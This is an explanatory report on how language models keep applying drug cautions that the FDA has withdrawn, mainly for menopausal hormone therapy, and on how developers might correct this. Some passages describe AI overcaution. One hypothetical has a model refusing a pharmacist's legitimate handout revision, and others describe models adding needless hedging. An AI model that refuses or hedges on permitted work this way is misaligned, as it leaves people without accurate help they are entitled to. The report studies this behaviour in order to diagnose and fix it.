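# Getting language models to stop applying cautions that authorities have withdrawn

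## How a model comes to hold a caution that no longer applies

A withdrawn caution is a warning, restriction or required precaution that the authority which issued it has since removed or narrowed. In 2025 and 2026, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew warnings it had required for menopausal hormone therapy. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text written over many years, and almost all of that text predates a recent withdrawal. A model can therefore keep repeating the caution, or hedging because of it, long after the authority has changed its position.

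In an invented example, a 56-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether Estring is safe. Her doctor has prescribed this soft vaginal ring, which releases a small dose of the hormone estradiol over 90 days. The chatbot replies that Estring carries the FDA's strongest warning, covering uterine cancer, heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, and that she should use the lowest dose for the shortest possible time. This reply follows the old warning, which the manufacturer, Pfizer, still had online in 2024 on a page for health professionals titled *ESTRING® Boxed Warning*.

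That warning is no longer on the label. Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA updates labels on multiple menopausal hormone therapies* (2026) lists Estring among the six products whose new labels the agency approved on February 12, 2026, and the new text, FDA's *ESTRING (estradiol vaginal system) Physician’s Leaflet*, has no boxed warning. A good answer today would include this change and a question about whether she has ever had a blood clot, a stroke or liver disease, because the new leaflet still rules the ring out for women with any of these. Repeating the old warning and leaving out these exclusions can both do harm. According to FDA's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms*, millions of women have avoided hormone therapy since the early 2000s out of fear of cancer and heart disease.

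### Labels, boxed warnings and contraindications

Regulators use "drug label" to mean the official prescribing information for a medicine, a long document that covers what the drug treats (its indications), the dose, the trials and the risks. The manufacturer drafts the label, the FDA reviews and approves it, and the manufacturer revises it as new information comes in.

The FDA can remove a risk from a drug's boxed warning but keep it elsewhere in the label, so "the FDA removed the warning" may be true of only one part of the label. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines* describes the boxed warning as bold text inside a black line, at the head of the full prescribing information, for dangers that may lead to death or serious injury. A contraindication is a situation in which the drug must not be used because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit.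 Other significant risks go in a section called warnings and precautions, for the doctor to weigh.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires a drug manufacturer to add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if nobody has established that it does. Some of these warnings are therefore likely to be removed later.

### Where facts and habits come from

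A language model produces text using its weights, a very large set of numbers. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. If thousands of documents mention Estring and then list the same four dangers, the model becomes more likely to list them too when Estring comes up. The weights contain no separate entry for Estring, so nobody can remove the warnings by deleting a line.

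*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), a study of what reference texts and language models contain about medicines, cites earlier work in which models answered a question more accurately when their training text contained more documents relevant to it.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of example answers and judgments about which of two answers is better. The model picks up much of its manner in this phase. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to write that studies have shown an effect without specifying which studies. They attributed this to the last phase of training, which is plausible, but they did not test the explanation. Developers also use this phase to teach a model to attach safety advice to medical answers and to refuse requests they consider dangerous.

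### Outdated belief, hedging habit, trained refusal

An unwanted caution in an answer can therefore have quite different causes, and the repair depends on which one is at work.

If someone asks the model directly whether Estring has a boxed warning and it answers yes, it has an outdated belief, meaning that its weights favour the old answer. The model needs the new fact, either in its prompt or in its weights. Telling it to be less cautious would be a bad fix, because it might then tone down both the false statement about the boxed warning and the true one about blood clots.

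Now suppose the model answers correctly that the FDA removed the boxed warning in 2026, but its reply to the patient still includes four paragraphs on the dangers of hormones and urges her to reconsider. This is a hedging habit. Supplying the label again will not help much, because the model already has the fact. The fix has to change how the model writes, through an instruction or through further training on answers that give only the cautions a patient needs.

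The amount a model hedges can change substantially even when the facts stay the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on questions about quitting smoking, with and without an instruction to apply caveats equally to all users and not to shorten replies for younger or less expert ones. With the instruction, the hedging score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 3.85 to 2.43. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet hedged slightly more, apparently because the instruction encouraged them to add caveats everywhere. Such an instruction can evidently backfire, so it needs to be tested on each model.

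A model can also refuse a request even when it knows the current label. For example, a pharmacist asks the model to rewrite an old Estring handout without the boxed warning, and it declines to remove safety information from medical material. When asked separately about the current label, it describes the label correctly. It refuses because it has learned to turn down requests that look like attempts to strip out warnings, as this one does. To correct this, the developer has to train the model on acceptable requests of this kind alongside ones it should still decline.

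Outright refusal may be rare for ordinary health questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes an audit of five chatbots as they stood in February 2025. They refused only two of 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Half of the answers were problematic, yet they carried few caveats. Those chatbots are old now and the rates may well have changed, but the audit shows that a model can be wrong without hedging at all.

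In practice the causes overlap. The advice to use "the lowest dose for the shortest time" was part of the old boxed warning, and FDA (2025) asked manufacturers to delete it along with the rest. It also sounds like the generic prudence a hedging model might attach to any drug. Someone who corrected the list of dangers but kept that advice as harmless would leave part of the withdrawn caution in place.

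A rough test of the cause is to put the current label in the prompt and ask again. If the caution disappears, the model probably held an outdated belief. If it stays, habit or refusal is the more likely cause, although Vladika and colleagues note that models sometimes reject the text they receive and fall back on what they learned in training. Counting words in the answers is of limited help. The automated scorer in *Same Question, Different Answers* flagged a drug's name whether the answer recommended the drug or warned against it, and an answer explaining that the dementia warning has been removed will also contain the words "dementia warning".

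### Why the old text persists

According to the FDA, it began approving the hormone therapy warnings in 2003 and asked for their removal in November 2025, so the old text had 22 years to spread. It spread partly because rules require pharmacies to give patients a printed leaflet every time they dispense a medicine containing estrogen, and websites copy the leaflets.

Vladika and colleagues could examine this kind of build-up directly because the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, publish its training text. They searched about 3 trillion tokens for the titles of reviews by Cochrane, which produces systematic summaries of medical evidence. Older reviews' titles tended to appear more often. A count of titles is only a proxy for how often the text repeats a review's conclusion. They hypothesise that frequent mention leads to outdated answers, which fits what they saw elsewhere.

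Training text also stops at a cutoff date, so a model whose text ends before November 2025 cannot have learned of the removal. A model with a later cutoff may still repeat the old caution. Vladika and colleagues tested models with cutoffs in 2023, and the models gave many outdated answers even though the vast majority of the revised conclusions in the test came out before that year. A cutoff in mid-2026 would add a few months of new text on hormone therapy to two decades of older text.

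Language models don't seem to know drug warnings well in general. Rayeed and colleagues found that Wikipedia names about 20% of the indications they sampled for 574 drugs and only about 10% of the contraindications. When Qwen2.5 models were asked to pick the right contraindication from five options from memory, they were correct 22 to 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These models were small by current standards, but if the pattern holds for larger ones, the withdrawn cautions that models retain will mostly be famous ones, while the contraindications that still apply will be among the facts they know least well. Over-removal, the loss of cautions that still apply along with the withdrawn one, is therefore a real concern in any repair.

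Removing a warning from a label mostly deletes text and leaves little record that the warning was withdrawn. Labels in the newer format list recent major changes near the top, but under the Code of Federal Regulations each entry gives only a section heading and a date, and the manufacturer must remove it at the first printing after a year. Labels in the older format, such as Estring's, need only a revision date. The explicit statements that a warning has been removed are in press releases and news stories, which are few compared with two decades of leaflets.

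Some of the new text also supports the old warning. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had long campaigned for strong warnings on hormone therapy, called many of the changes unsubstantiated and had urged the FDA to wait for more safety data. A model should be able to report this dispute, but each article supporting the warning also adds a recent document that presents the old caution as sound advice.

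Secondary sources, such as encyclopedias, health sites and databases, also restate what labels contain. Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger (2014), in *Drug Safety in the Digital Age*, checked how quickly Wikipedia reflected new FDA safety warnings from 2011 and 2012. Volunteers updated 41% of the articles within two weeks and 23% later than that, while 36% "remained unchanged more than one year later" (quoted in Gaffney, 2014, *Researchers Say FDA Should Take More Active Role*). The sample was small, at 22 warnings according to CBS News' *Wikipedia drug entries often inaccurate or outdated, study finds*, so 36% is about eight. Within two weeks, editors had updated 58% of the articles on drugs with more than a million American patients, compared with 20% for less common drugs.

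The study covered only added warnings. Removals presumably take longer to spread, since an unneeded warning looks harmless while a missing one can hurt someone. The hormone therapy decision got far more publicity than most label changes, though, which should speed its spread. Still, Embi, Acharya and colleagues (2006), in *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals*, warned that consumer health sites might take days or weeks to reflect even the withdrawal of a whole drug from the market.

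Estring is a current example. On August 28, 2026, half a year after the FDA approved the new label, DrugCentral, a drug database that researchers rely on, was still serving the old one. DrugCentral's copy included the pointer to the boxed warnings and printed the patient leaflet's sentence about estrogen and dementia twice. Pfizer's own version, *ESTRING (estradiol vaginal system)* (2026), has an April revision date. Rayeed and colleagues recommend sending medication-safety questions to DrugCentral, among other sources. That is sensible advice for finding contraindications that Wikipedia leaves out, but a system that follows it for Estring could pick up the withdrawn caution again.

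### Retrieval, fine-tuning and knowledge editing

Retrieval means finding current documents when a user asks a question and placing them in the model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. The model then answers open-book (with the text in front of it) instead of closed-book (from training alone). In an example from *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), the question was whether clozapine's label has a boxed warning for agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A retrieval system answered yes and cited the boxed warning. GPT-5-mini, answering closed-book, also said yes but cited nothing and did not mention the box.

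Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions about hormone therapy paired with answers that follow the current label. It changes the model's weights and, depending on the examples, can alter the facts the model states, its writing habits or what it refuses, including in ways nobody intended.

Knowledge editing is meant to update a single fact without general retraining. The editor changes selected weights, or attaches a memory of edits to the model, so that it gives the new answer about Estring's boxed warning. The editor must state exactly what the model should now answer, which takes some care when the regulator has removed a risk from one part of a label and kept it in another.

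## Stating exactly what was withdrawn

Retrieval, fine-tuning and knowledge editing all need an exact statement of what changed. The sentence "the FDA removed the hormone therapy warning" doesn't specify which warning was removed, from which part of the label, for which products and which women, or since when.

A usable change record has seven entries: the old statement, the new statement, the products and patients covered, what remains in force, the date, the jurisdiction and the reason. What remains in force is probably the easiest to neglect, since authorities announcing a removal have little reason to discuss it at length.

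Press material is a poor source for the record. On November 10, 2025, the FDA and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), each published an account of the same decision. In its notice, the FDA asks companies to remove only dementia from the whole label. Cardiovascular disease and breast cancer leave the boxed warning but stay elsewhere in the labels of systemic products, which carry hormones through the whole body. HHS's *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings* says companies are to "remove references to risks of cardiovascular disease, breast cancer, and probable dementia" from product labeling, so a reader would conclude that all three risks were leaving the label.

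Reuters used the looser wording again in February 2026. Harvard Health's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy black box warnings* said the boxed warnings would come off every hormone therapy containing estrogen, although one kind of product keeps a boxed warning. A developer who built training examples from these summaries would teach a model to drop warnings that still apply.

### The hormone therapy record

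In its request, the FDA treats systemic products differently from vaginal ones. Among systemic products, it singles out estrogen without a progestogen, the second hormone that protects the lining of the uterus.

| In the old boxed warning | Systemic estrogen alone | Other systemic products | Vaginal estrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Leaves the box, stays elsewhere in the label | Leaves the box, stays elsewhere in the label | Leaves the box; remaining safety text becomes shorter |
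| Breast cancer | Leaves the box, stays elsewhere in the label | Leaves the box, stays elsewhere in the label | Leaves the box; remaining safety text becomes shorter |
| Probable dementia | Leaves the whole label | Leaves the whole label | Leaves the whole label |
| Endometrial cancer (in the lining of the uterus) | Stays in the box | Leaves the box | Leaves the box |
| Lowest effective dose for the shortest time | Leaves the box | Leaves the box | Leaves the box |

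Labels for systemic products now also include advice that doctors consider starting treatment for moderate to severe hot flashes in women who are under 60 or less than 10 years past menopause, and they add trial results for women aged 50 to 59. A model that had only lost the old warning would lack this age limit, which was not in the old statement.

Which cautions remain in force also depends on the patient. In *From Established Care to Precision Menopause Medicine*, a review of current treatment, Iuhas, Marinescu and colleagues (2026) explain that a woman who takes systemic estrogen needs a progestogen or some other protection against endometrial cancer if she has a uterus, but generally not if she has had a total hysterectomy. The right answer to a woman's question about an estrogen gel therefore depends on her surgical history, even though the boxed warning on the package is the same.

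In response to the FDA's decision, the American Society of Clinical Oncology warned that systemic therapy remains contraindicated for people who have had breast cancer, particularly hormone receptor-positive breast cancer. Consultant360's *HHS, FDA Initiate Removal of Black Box Warning* quotes the warning.

The record of the withdrawal needs a separate date for each product, because in November 2025 the FDA only requested label changes. RAPS's *FDA approves labeling changes* sorts the first six approvals, of February 12, 2026, by type: Prometrium is a progestogen, Divigel, Cenestin and Enjuvia are systemic estrogens, Bijuva combines the two hormones, and Estring is a vaginal estrogen. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that approvals for three estradiol patches followed on October 30, bringing the total to nine. Twenty-nine companies had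 proposed changes by then, and the FDA was still reviewing their submissions.

Old and new labels are therefore both in circulation. The statement "Hormone therapy no longer has a boxed warning" is false for systemic estrogen-only products and premature for any product whose new label the FDA has not yet approved. A model can safely say that the FDA has asked all manufacturers to make the change and has approved it for particular products, which the model should name.

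### Was the FDA right about hormone therapy?

The last entry in the record, the reason, is where people disagree.

The old boxed warnings were based on the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a set of large trials that began in the 1990s. Investigators stopped the two main trials early, after seeing more breast cancer with combined therapy and more strokes with estrogen alone. The FDA now argues that the women in these trials did not represent typical patients well. Their average age was 63, while troublesome hot flashes usually start between 45 and 55. The dementia finding came from women aged 65 to 79.

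The agency also thinks too few women get treatment. About 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020. In a survey the agency cites, about 34% of women in roughly that age group had moderate to severe hot flashes, which would be about 14 million women. Only around 2 million received a prescription for systemic estrogen. Not all the others would want hormones or could safely take them, and low use does not by itself make a warning wrong.

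In *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, Cunningham, Galea and colleagues (2026) support the change on behalf of two research societies. They point out that the WHI tested conjugated equine estrogens, which contain very little estradiol, while most current products use estradiol itself. Swallowed estrogen also carries a higher risk of blood clots than estrogen absorbed through the skin. They also cite a Danish trial that assigned 1,006 healthy, recently menopausal women to hormones or no treatment. After ten years, the treated group had a lower combined rate of death, heart failure and heart attack, with no increase in cancer, clots or stroke. However, the women knew whether they were getting hormones, and the trial was much smaller than the WHI.

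Some evidence in the same article is less favourable. Two later trials, KEEPS and ELITE, measured the thickness of artery walls instead of counting heart attacks. ELITE found slower thickening when women started estradiol within six years of menopause, while KEEPS found no difference from placebo. Neither found that hormones improved cognition. A pooled analysis of individual patients also found a greater relative risk of breast cancer when women started systemic therapy before or soon after menopause than when they waited. Because starting early may be better for the heart but not for breast cancer risk, a model that learns the new advice about starting early still needs the breast cancer warning that stays in systemic labels.

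The main complaint about the evidence is that there was no new trial. Iuhas and colleagues describe the revision as a change in risk communication, with the underlying evidence unchanged. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the FDA was wrong, since an agency can reasonably decide that it had placed an old finding too prominently. It does mean that a model should not tell anyone that new research has shown hormone therapy to be safe.

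Critics also object that the agency should have asked its independent advisers to consider the revisions in public (OPB, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, 2025). The agency had held an expert panel in July 2025 and then invited public comment, but EconoTimes, relaying The Guardian, reports that it convened no advisory committee in November 2025 or for the patches a year later. At the later briefing, officials said they could provide the supporting evidence afterwards.

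Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the change, had promised to publish a review by the agency's scientists. A person with direct knowledge of the plans told ABC 17 News that Makary meant an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, which he had written with three other FDA officials. Makary discloses in the article that he earns royalties from a book with a chapter on hormone therapy. Public Citizen concluded that the new labels reflect Makary's opinion.

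HHS gave critics more to object to by promoting the drugs when it announced the label change. Its fact sheet links hormone therapy to a 50% lower risk of heart attack, 64% less cognitive decline and a 35% lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Vintage Data, Modern Misinformation* objects that the government based its claims about the heart, bones and brain on old publications when newer and better ones exist. HHS also called the increase in breast cancer in the WHI statistically non-significant, whereas the FDA's notice states only that investigators reported an increased risk.

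The new labels are more modest than the publicity. According to OPB, they mostly match medical guidelines, which recommend the drugs to younger women without complicating risks, for a limited time. Iuhas and colleagues add that doctors should not prescribe hormones mainly to prevent heart disease or dementia. Whoever writes the correction should take the new statement from the label, because one taken from the fact sheet would replace an outdated warning with a promise of protection against Alzheimer's, which could do more harm than the warning did.

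### Three shorter records

The other cases involve different kinds of drugs. GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as Wegovy and Ozempic, imitate a gut hormone and reduce blood sugar and appetite. Risankizumab (Skyrizi) blocks the immune signal interleukin-23 and treats psoriasis and inflammatory bowel disease. Varenicline (Chantix) helps people stop smoking. The entries below come from FDA (2026) for the GLP-1 drugs, Smith's *FDA Label Change Drops Mandatory TB Screening for Risankizumab* (2026) for risankizumab, and FDA (2016) for varenicline.

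| Entry | GLP-1 weight-loss drugs | Risankizumab | Varenicline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old statement | Potential risk of suicidal thoughts and behavior, under warnings and precautions | Evaluate all patients for tuberculosis before treatment | Serious mental health side effects, in the boxed warning |
| New statement | FDA review found no increased risk | Consider evaluation, using clinical judgment | Risk is lower than previously suspected, and the benefits of quitting outweigh it |
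| Products and patients | Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound | Skyrizi in all four approved uses | Chantix, and part of the box on Zyban |
| Still in force | Tell a professional about new depression, suicidal thoughts or mood changes | Testing where history, exposure or other drugs raise concern | Warning outside the box; stop the drug and call a professional if mood or behavior changes |
| Date | Requested January 13, 2026 | Announced October 23, 2026 | December 16, 2016 |
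| Jurisdiction | United States | United States | United States |
| Reason | Pooled trials and a large cohort study | Weak evidence for routine testing, according to psoriasis specialists | A large trial that the FDA had required |

#### GLP-1 drugs

The suicidality warning appeared only on the three brands approved for weight loss, because older weight-loss medicines had prompted reports of suicidal thoughts. Ozempic never carried it, although it contains the same ingredient as Wegovy, semaglutide. The plausible statement "The FDA has removed Ozempic's suicide warning" is therefore false. Other kinds of weight-loss drug still carry similar warnings.

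The evidence for this withdrawal is strong. Individual trials had recorded too few cases to give a firm estimate, so the FDA pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 took a GLP-1 drug. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. It then compared insurance records for 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another class of diabetes medicine, and found no increase in intentional self-harm with GLP-1 drugs. The result also held among those with obesity, who are closer to the group the warning addressed.

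Ten months later, on November 9, 2026, the FDA required every GLP-1 drug to carry a warning about a potential increased risk of NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy), a rare condition that causes sudden, painless loss of vision in one eye, sometimes permanently (FDA, 2026). The agency's list of GLP-1 drugs has twelve brand names, including Ozempic. If a developer had spent the spring teaching a model that Wegovy had lost a warning, and the model had learned the broader idea that regulators now consider these drugs safer than they once thought, that idea would have been misleading by winter.

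#### Risankizumab

Here the label changed from "must" to "consider", so a model would be wrong to tell a doctor either that the test is compulsory or that nobody needs it any more. Smith notes that testing may still make sense for patients who live in or come from regions where tuberculosis is common, and for those taking other drugs that suppress the immune system.

Smith connects the label revision with a joint statement by two psoriasis organizations, which about 87.5% of their members endorsed. The statement concluded that evidence for routine testing with this type of drug is weak, and that testing itself causes harm through false positives and unnecessary treatment. But it concerns people with psoriasis, while the new label also covers Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The record should therefore list the statement as background, not as the FDA's own explanation for the revision.

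Overgeneralising from risankizumab would be dangerous. Routine testing began with TNF inhibitors, an older class with a well-established risk of reactivating dormant tuberculosis, and the requirements for those drugs and for JAK inhibitors have not changed. The joint statement does not cover ustekinumab, which blocks interleukin-23 along with a related signal. Commentators expect that labels for similar drugs could follow risankizumab's, but a model should not assume those changes before the FDA approves them.

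#### Varenicline

Varenicline is the oldest of these cases and has the clearest evidence. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2009 after reports of hostility, depression and suicidal behavior, and required the manufacturers to run a trial. That trial, EAGLES, assigned about 8,000 smokers, half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, bupropion (Zyban), nicotine patches or placebo.

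Among people without a psychiatric history, 3.1% of those on varenicline had a significant psychiatric side effect, compared with 4.1% on placebo. Among people with a psychiatric history, the figures were 12.2% and 9.5%. Varenicline also helped people quit smoking. In the group without a psychiatric history, 38% of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes for the last four weeks of treatment, compared with 14% on placebo. The FDA took the results to an advisory committee, whose recommendations supported removing the boxed warning.

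The FDA still wrote that varenicline carries a psychiatric risk, especially for people with current or past mental illness, and it kept a warning in the label. "EAGLES showed that varenicline has no psychiatric side effects" would therefore be a bad replacement for the old caution. Zyban's box contained two warnings, one about quitting smoking and one about suicidality that applies to all antidepressants, and the FDA removed only the first.

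### How doctors responded when the varenicline box went

Withdrawing a caution does not necessarily change what people do. In *Trends in Incident Varenicline Prescribing Among Veterans*, Gerlach, Van and colleagues (2022) counted new varenicline prescriptions each month among 3.6 million smokers in the US veterans' health system from 2007 to 2019.

| Month | New users per 1,000 smokers |
|---|---|
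| October 2007, the peak | 6.2 |
| February 2008, first FDA warning | 3.4 |
| July 2009, boxed warning added | 1.0 |
| December 2016, box removed | 1.1 |
| December 2019 | 1.3 |

Prescribing fell from 6.2 to 1.0 and had barely recovered three years after the removal, as is usually reported, but more than half of the fall came before the first warning. The veterans' system had only begun offering the drug in January 2007, and use rose sharply over the next nine months, so the peak may partly reflect smokers who had been waiting for something new. Prescribing in 2019 was roughly 40% of its February 2008 level of 3.4 and about 20% of its peak.

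Gerlach and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients may not have heard about the removal, because agencies publicise new warnings more than reversals. They also mention lingering fear, a preference for alternatives that seemed less risky, and a price that more than doubled between 2013 and 2018. They could not separate these explanations. New use of nicotine replacement also fell after 2016, from 9.0 to 5.7 per 1,000, so demand for help with quitting may have fallen.

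After the warning was removed, new use rose significantly only among veterans with a mental health diagnosis, the group at greatest risk. This fits poorly with the idea that doctors were still following the warning. The study's proposed explanation is that these patients may already have tried nicotine replacement without success, and that their doctors felt better able to monitor them.

The study looked at prescriptions, mostly for men in a single health system, so it can't show what a language model will do. But it does show that current practice is a bad guide to whether a caution is still official. A developer who asked clinicians in 2019 how freely they prescribed varenicline might well have concluded that the boxed warning was still in place.

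### When experts or other countries disagree

A developer correcting a model on hormone therapy has to decide how the model should handle the dispute. The model could simply repeat the current label, which is easy to check, but a woman with a complicated history might never learn that specialists disagree about her kind of treatment. It could instead weigh the evidence and side with the critics where they seem right, but it can then present the old caution as an official rule when it is now only the opinion of some experts.

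Iuhas and colleagues faced much the same problem in their review, and their solution would suit a model. They used regulators for what is approved and required in a given country, professional guidelines for recommended practice, and studies for the size of benefits and risks. They did not use any of these to overrule the others outside its own role. A model working this way would state the FDA's current position as a fact about the FDA and attribute any differing view to the people who hold it.

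How much of the disagreement belongs in an answer depends on the product. There is little disagreement over low-dose vaginal estrogen. Iuhas and colleagues report that both The Menopause Society and the International Menopause Society supported removing its boxed warning, so a paragraph about the controversy would only be a hedge in an answer to someone using Estring.

Systemic therapy is more contested. The International Menopause Society wanted a scientific review of those warnings and did not support removing all of them. The Menopause Society stressed discussing risks with each patient. The European Menopause and Andropause Society welcomed the FDA's decision but cautioned that hormones are not right for everyone. The president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, however, praised the changes in a statement quoted in AARP's *Hormone Replacement Therapy for Menopause*.

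Suppose a 64-year-old American asks about starting an estrogen patch 12 years after menopause. A good answer would explain that the FDA has been moving the heart disease and breast cancer warnings out of the boxed warning, that both remain elsewhere in the label, and that the advice about starting treatment concerns women who are younger or closer to menopause. It would also include questions about whether she still has her uterus and whether she has had cancer or clots. A sentence on the disagreement among specialists would be useful to her, because she is outside the group with the strongest case for treatment. For a healthy 51-year-old with severe hot flashes, that sentence could be shorter or left out.

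The FDA has no say over labels in Europe, so a caution it has withdrawn may still be in force there. Iuhas and colleagues advise European clinicians to keep following the European Medicines Agency, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and national product information. If any of these still requires a warning, a model that omits it for a local patient is wrong, even if the same answer would be correct in the United States. Developers therefore shouldn't try to erase the old text from the model. The model needs to retain both versions and use the one that applies in the patient's country, and graders need an answer key for each country.

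Often the user's question doesn't show which country they are in. A brand name may indicate it, but a question in English could come from Ohio, Leeds or Melbourne. Naming the country in the answer ("in the United States, the FDA has...") takes a few words and lets a reader elsewhere notice that the rule may not apply to them. For most questions that is probably enough. If the user is about to start or stop a drug, asking which country they are in is worth the extra exchange.

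Finally, each record needs the date someone last checked it. The GLP-1 entry changed within ten months, and the list of revised hormone labels grew in October. In late November, *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) reported another set of recommendations.

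## Testing whether the old caution is still applied

Once a developer has an exact record of what the FDA withdrew, the next step is to test whether a model still applies it. The old text is much more common than the new, but published tests of outdated medical knowledge only partly support the assumption that a model will therefore keep applying the old caution.

### How often models give outdated medical answers

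Vladika and colleagues built their test from Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. A small OpenAI model turned each review's objective into a question and assigned the review's conclusion one of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. This produced MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. These form a second set, MedChangeQA, whose verdicts two annotators (one of them a physician) checked by hand.

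Eight models then answered closed-book by choosing one of the three verdicts. On the changed questions they gave the superseded verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, and random guessing would give it 33% of the time. The models also did only about as well as guessing when scored against the latest verdicts, so they probably didn't know Cochrane's position on many questions in either version. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how much outdated knowledge the models have. They certainly have some, because Vladika and colleagues read a large number of the models' explanations and report that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

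The same experiment suggests that the quantity of text alone doesn't decide the answer. Two of the eight models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, had extra training on PubMed, which holds the abstracts of all these reviews, old and new. They still gave the superseded verdict 37% of the time, so including the new text in training is not enough. OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts slightly better than the superseded ones, even though its training text mentions older reviews more often. Llama 3.3 did better still. Vladika and colleagues suggest that its developer, Meta, may have used better data or given recent text more weight, but Meta doesn't publish the data, so outsiders can't check.

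Stronger models know a good deal of current guidance. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of guidelines that the same professional body had issued on the same topic, and extracted 721 differences. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question in a benchmark called TempoMed-Bench. The options were the current advice, the older advice, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

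All fourteen models chose the current advice more often than the older advice. GPT-5 picked the current option 70.7% of the time and the older one 15.1%. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, had the narrowest margin, at 54% to 27%. Older advice still influences models, since GPT-5 chose it five times as often as the two wrong alternatives combined. These figures may slightly overstate how well the models would do in practice, because each question names the year of its guideline, which a patient asking about a drug won't do.

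Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question so that the older advice became the right answer. Models that always favored old text would have done well on these questions, but accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. Guan and colleagues think training may have made the models forget the older versions. Another possibility is that the models gave the same answer largely regardless of the year. A further experiment fits this second explanation. Five models had to say, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old advice and with the new. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the other three never did.

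This may be a problem for anyone who needs a model to keep two versions of a warning separate, such as one for the United States and one for Europe. Search tools did not reliably fix it. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to two agent systems that look up medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni. ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-4.1's by 1.2. Biomni lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 3 points and raised GPT-4.1's by 1. In one of the failures, the system found the right guideline, then ran a web search that added other documents, and the model answered wrongly.

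### Does the training cutoff explain it?

Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell gradually, in roughly a straight line, as guidelines got newer, even among guidelines issued well before the cutoff date. They think this is because newer advice is scarcer in the training text. If the models were only missing recent text, their accuracy should drop sharply for guidance issued after the cutoff.

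*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) compares the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline and turns the differences into 363 multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training text ends before the newer version, scored much lower than the other models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which were trained on later text, all scored above 90%. The paper attributes the gap to newer training data. That is probably part of the reason, but the later models are also much more capable in general, and comparing LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-3.3-70B can't separate the two effects.

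The results are easier to reconcile if the amount of new text matters more than its date. People wrote a great deal about COVID-19 treatment between 2021 and 2023, and the older guideline had less than two years to spread before the newer one replaced it. Most guideline revisions get far less attention. Hormone therapy is an intermediate case, because the removal of its warning got heavy news coverage but leaflets had carried the warning for 22 years.

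The most recent study comes closest to testing models on newly withdrawn cautions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 texts of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. They found substantive changes in 140 topics and wrote 630 patient cases around them. Seven of Google's Gemini models proposed plans for these cases in their own words. Without search or supporting text, the plans followed the updated recommendation 70.9% of the time on average.

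On a broader set of 3,200 cases, the weakest of the same models scored 71.6% and the strongest 83.1%. The graders looked for slightly different things in the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but recently changed guidance seems harder for the models. Bergamaschi and colleagues write that the models often reverted to superseded recommendations. The remaining 29% will also include plans with other faults, such as a missing test.

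A model may never have learned the old warning about an obscure drug, and a larger model may know little more. Rayeed and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The larger model was 18.3 points more accurate on what drugs treat, but only 5 points more accurate on who must avoid them.

### No test yet on the changed labels

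As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of chatbots on the revised hormone therapy labels or on the suicidality warning that the FDA asked makers of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to remove.

*Evaluation of the accuracy and readability of large language model responses* (2025) describes a broader test, in which expert reviewers rated four chatbots on 35 questions about menopause and hormone therapy. On the 20 questions from patients, ChatGPT 3.5 was accurate on 70%, ChatGPT 4.0 on 60% and Gemini on 30%. The chatbots were already old when the study appeared on December 2, 2025. That was three weeks after the FDA's request, so the reviewers would presumably have given a good rating to a chatbot that repeated the boxed warning in full.

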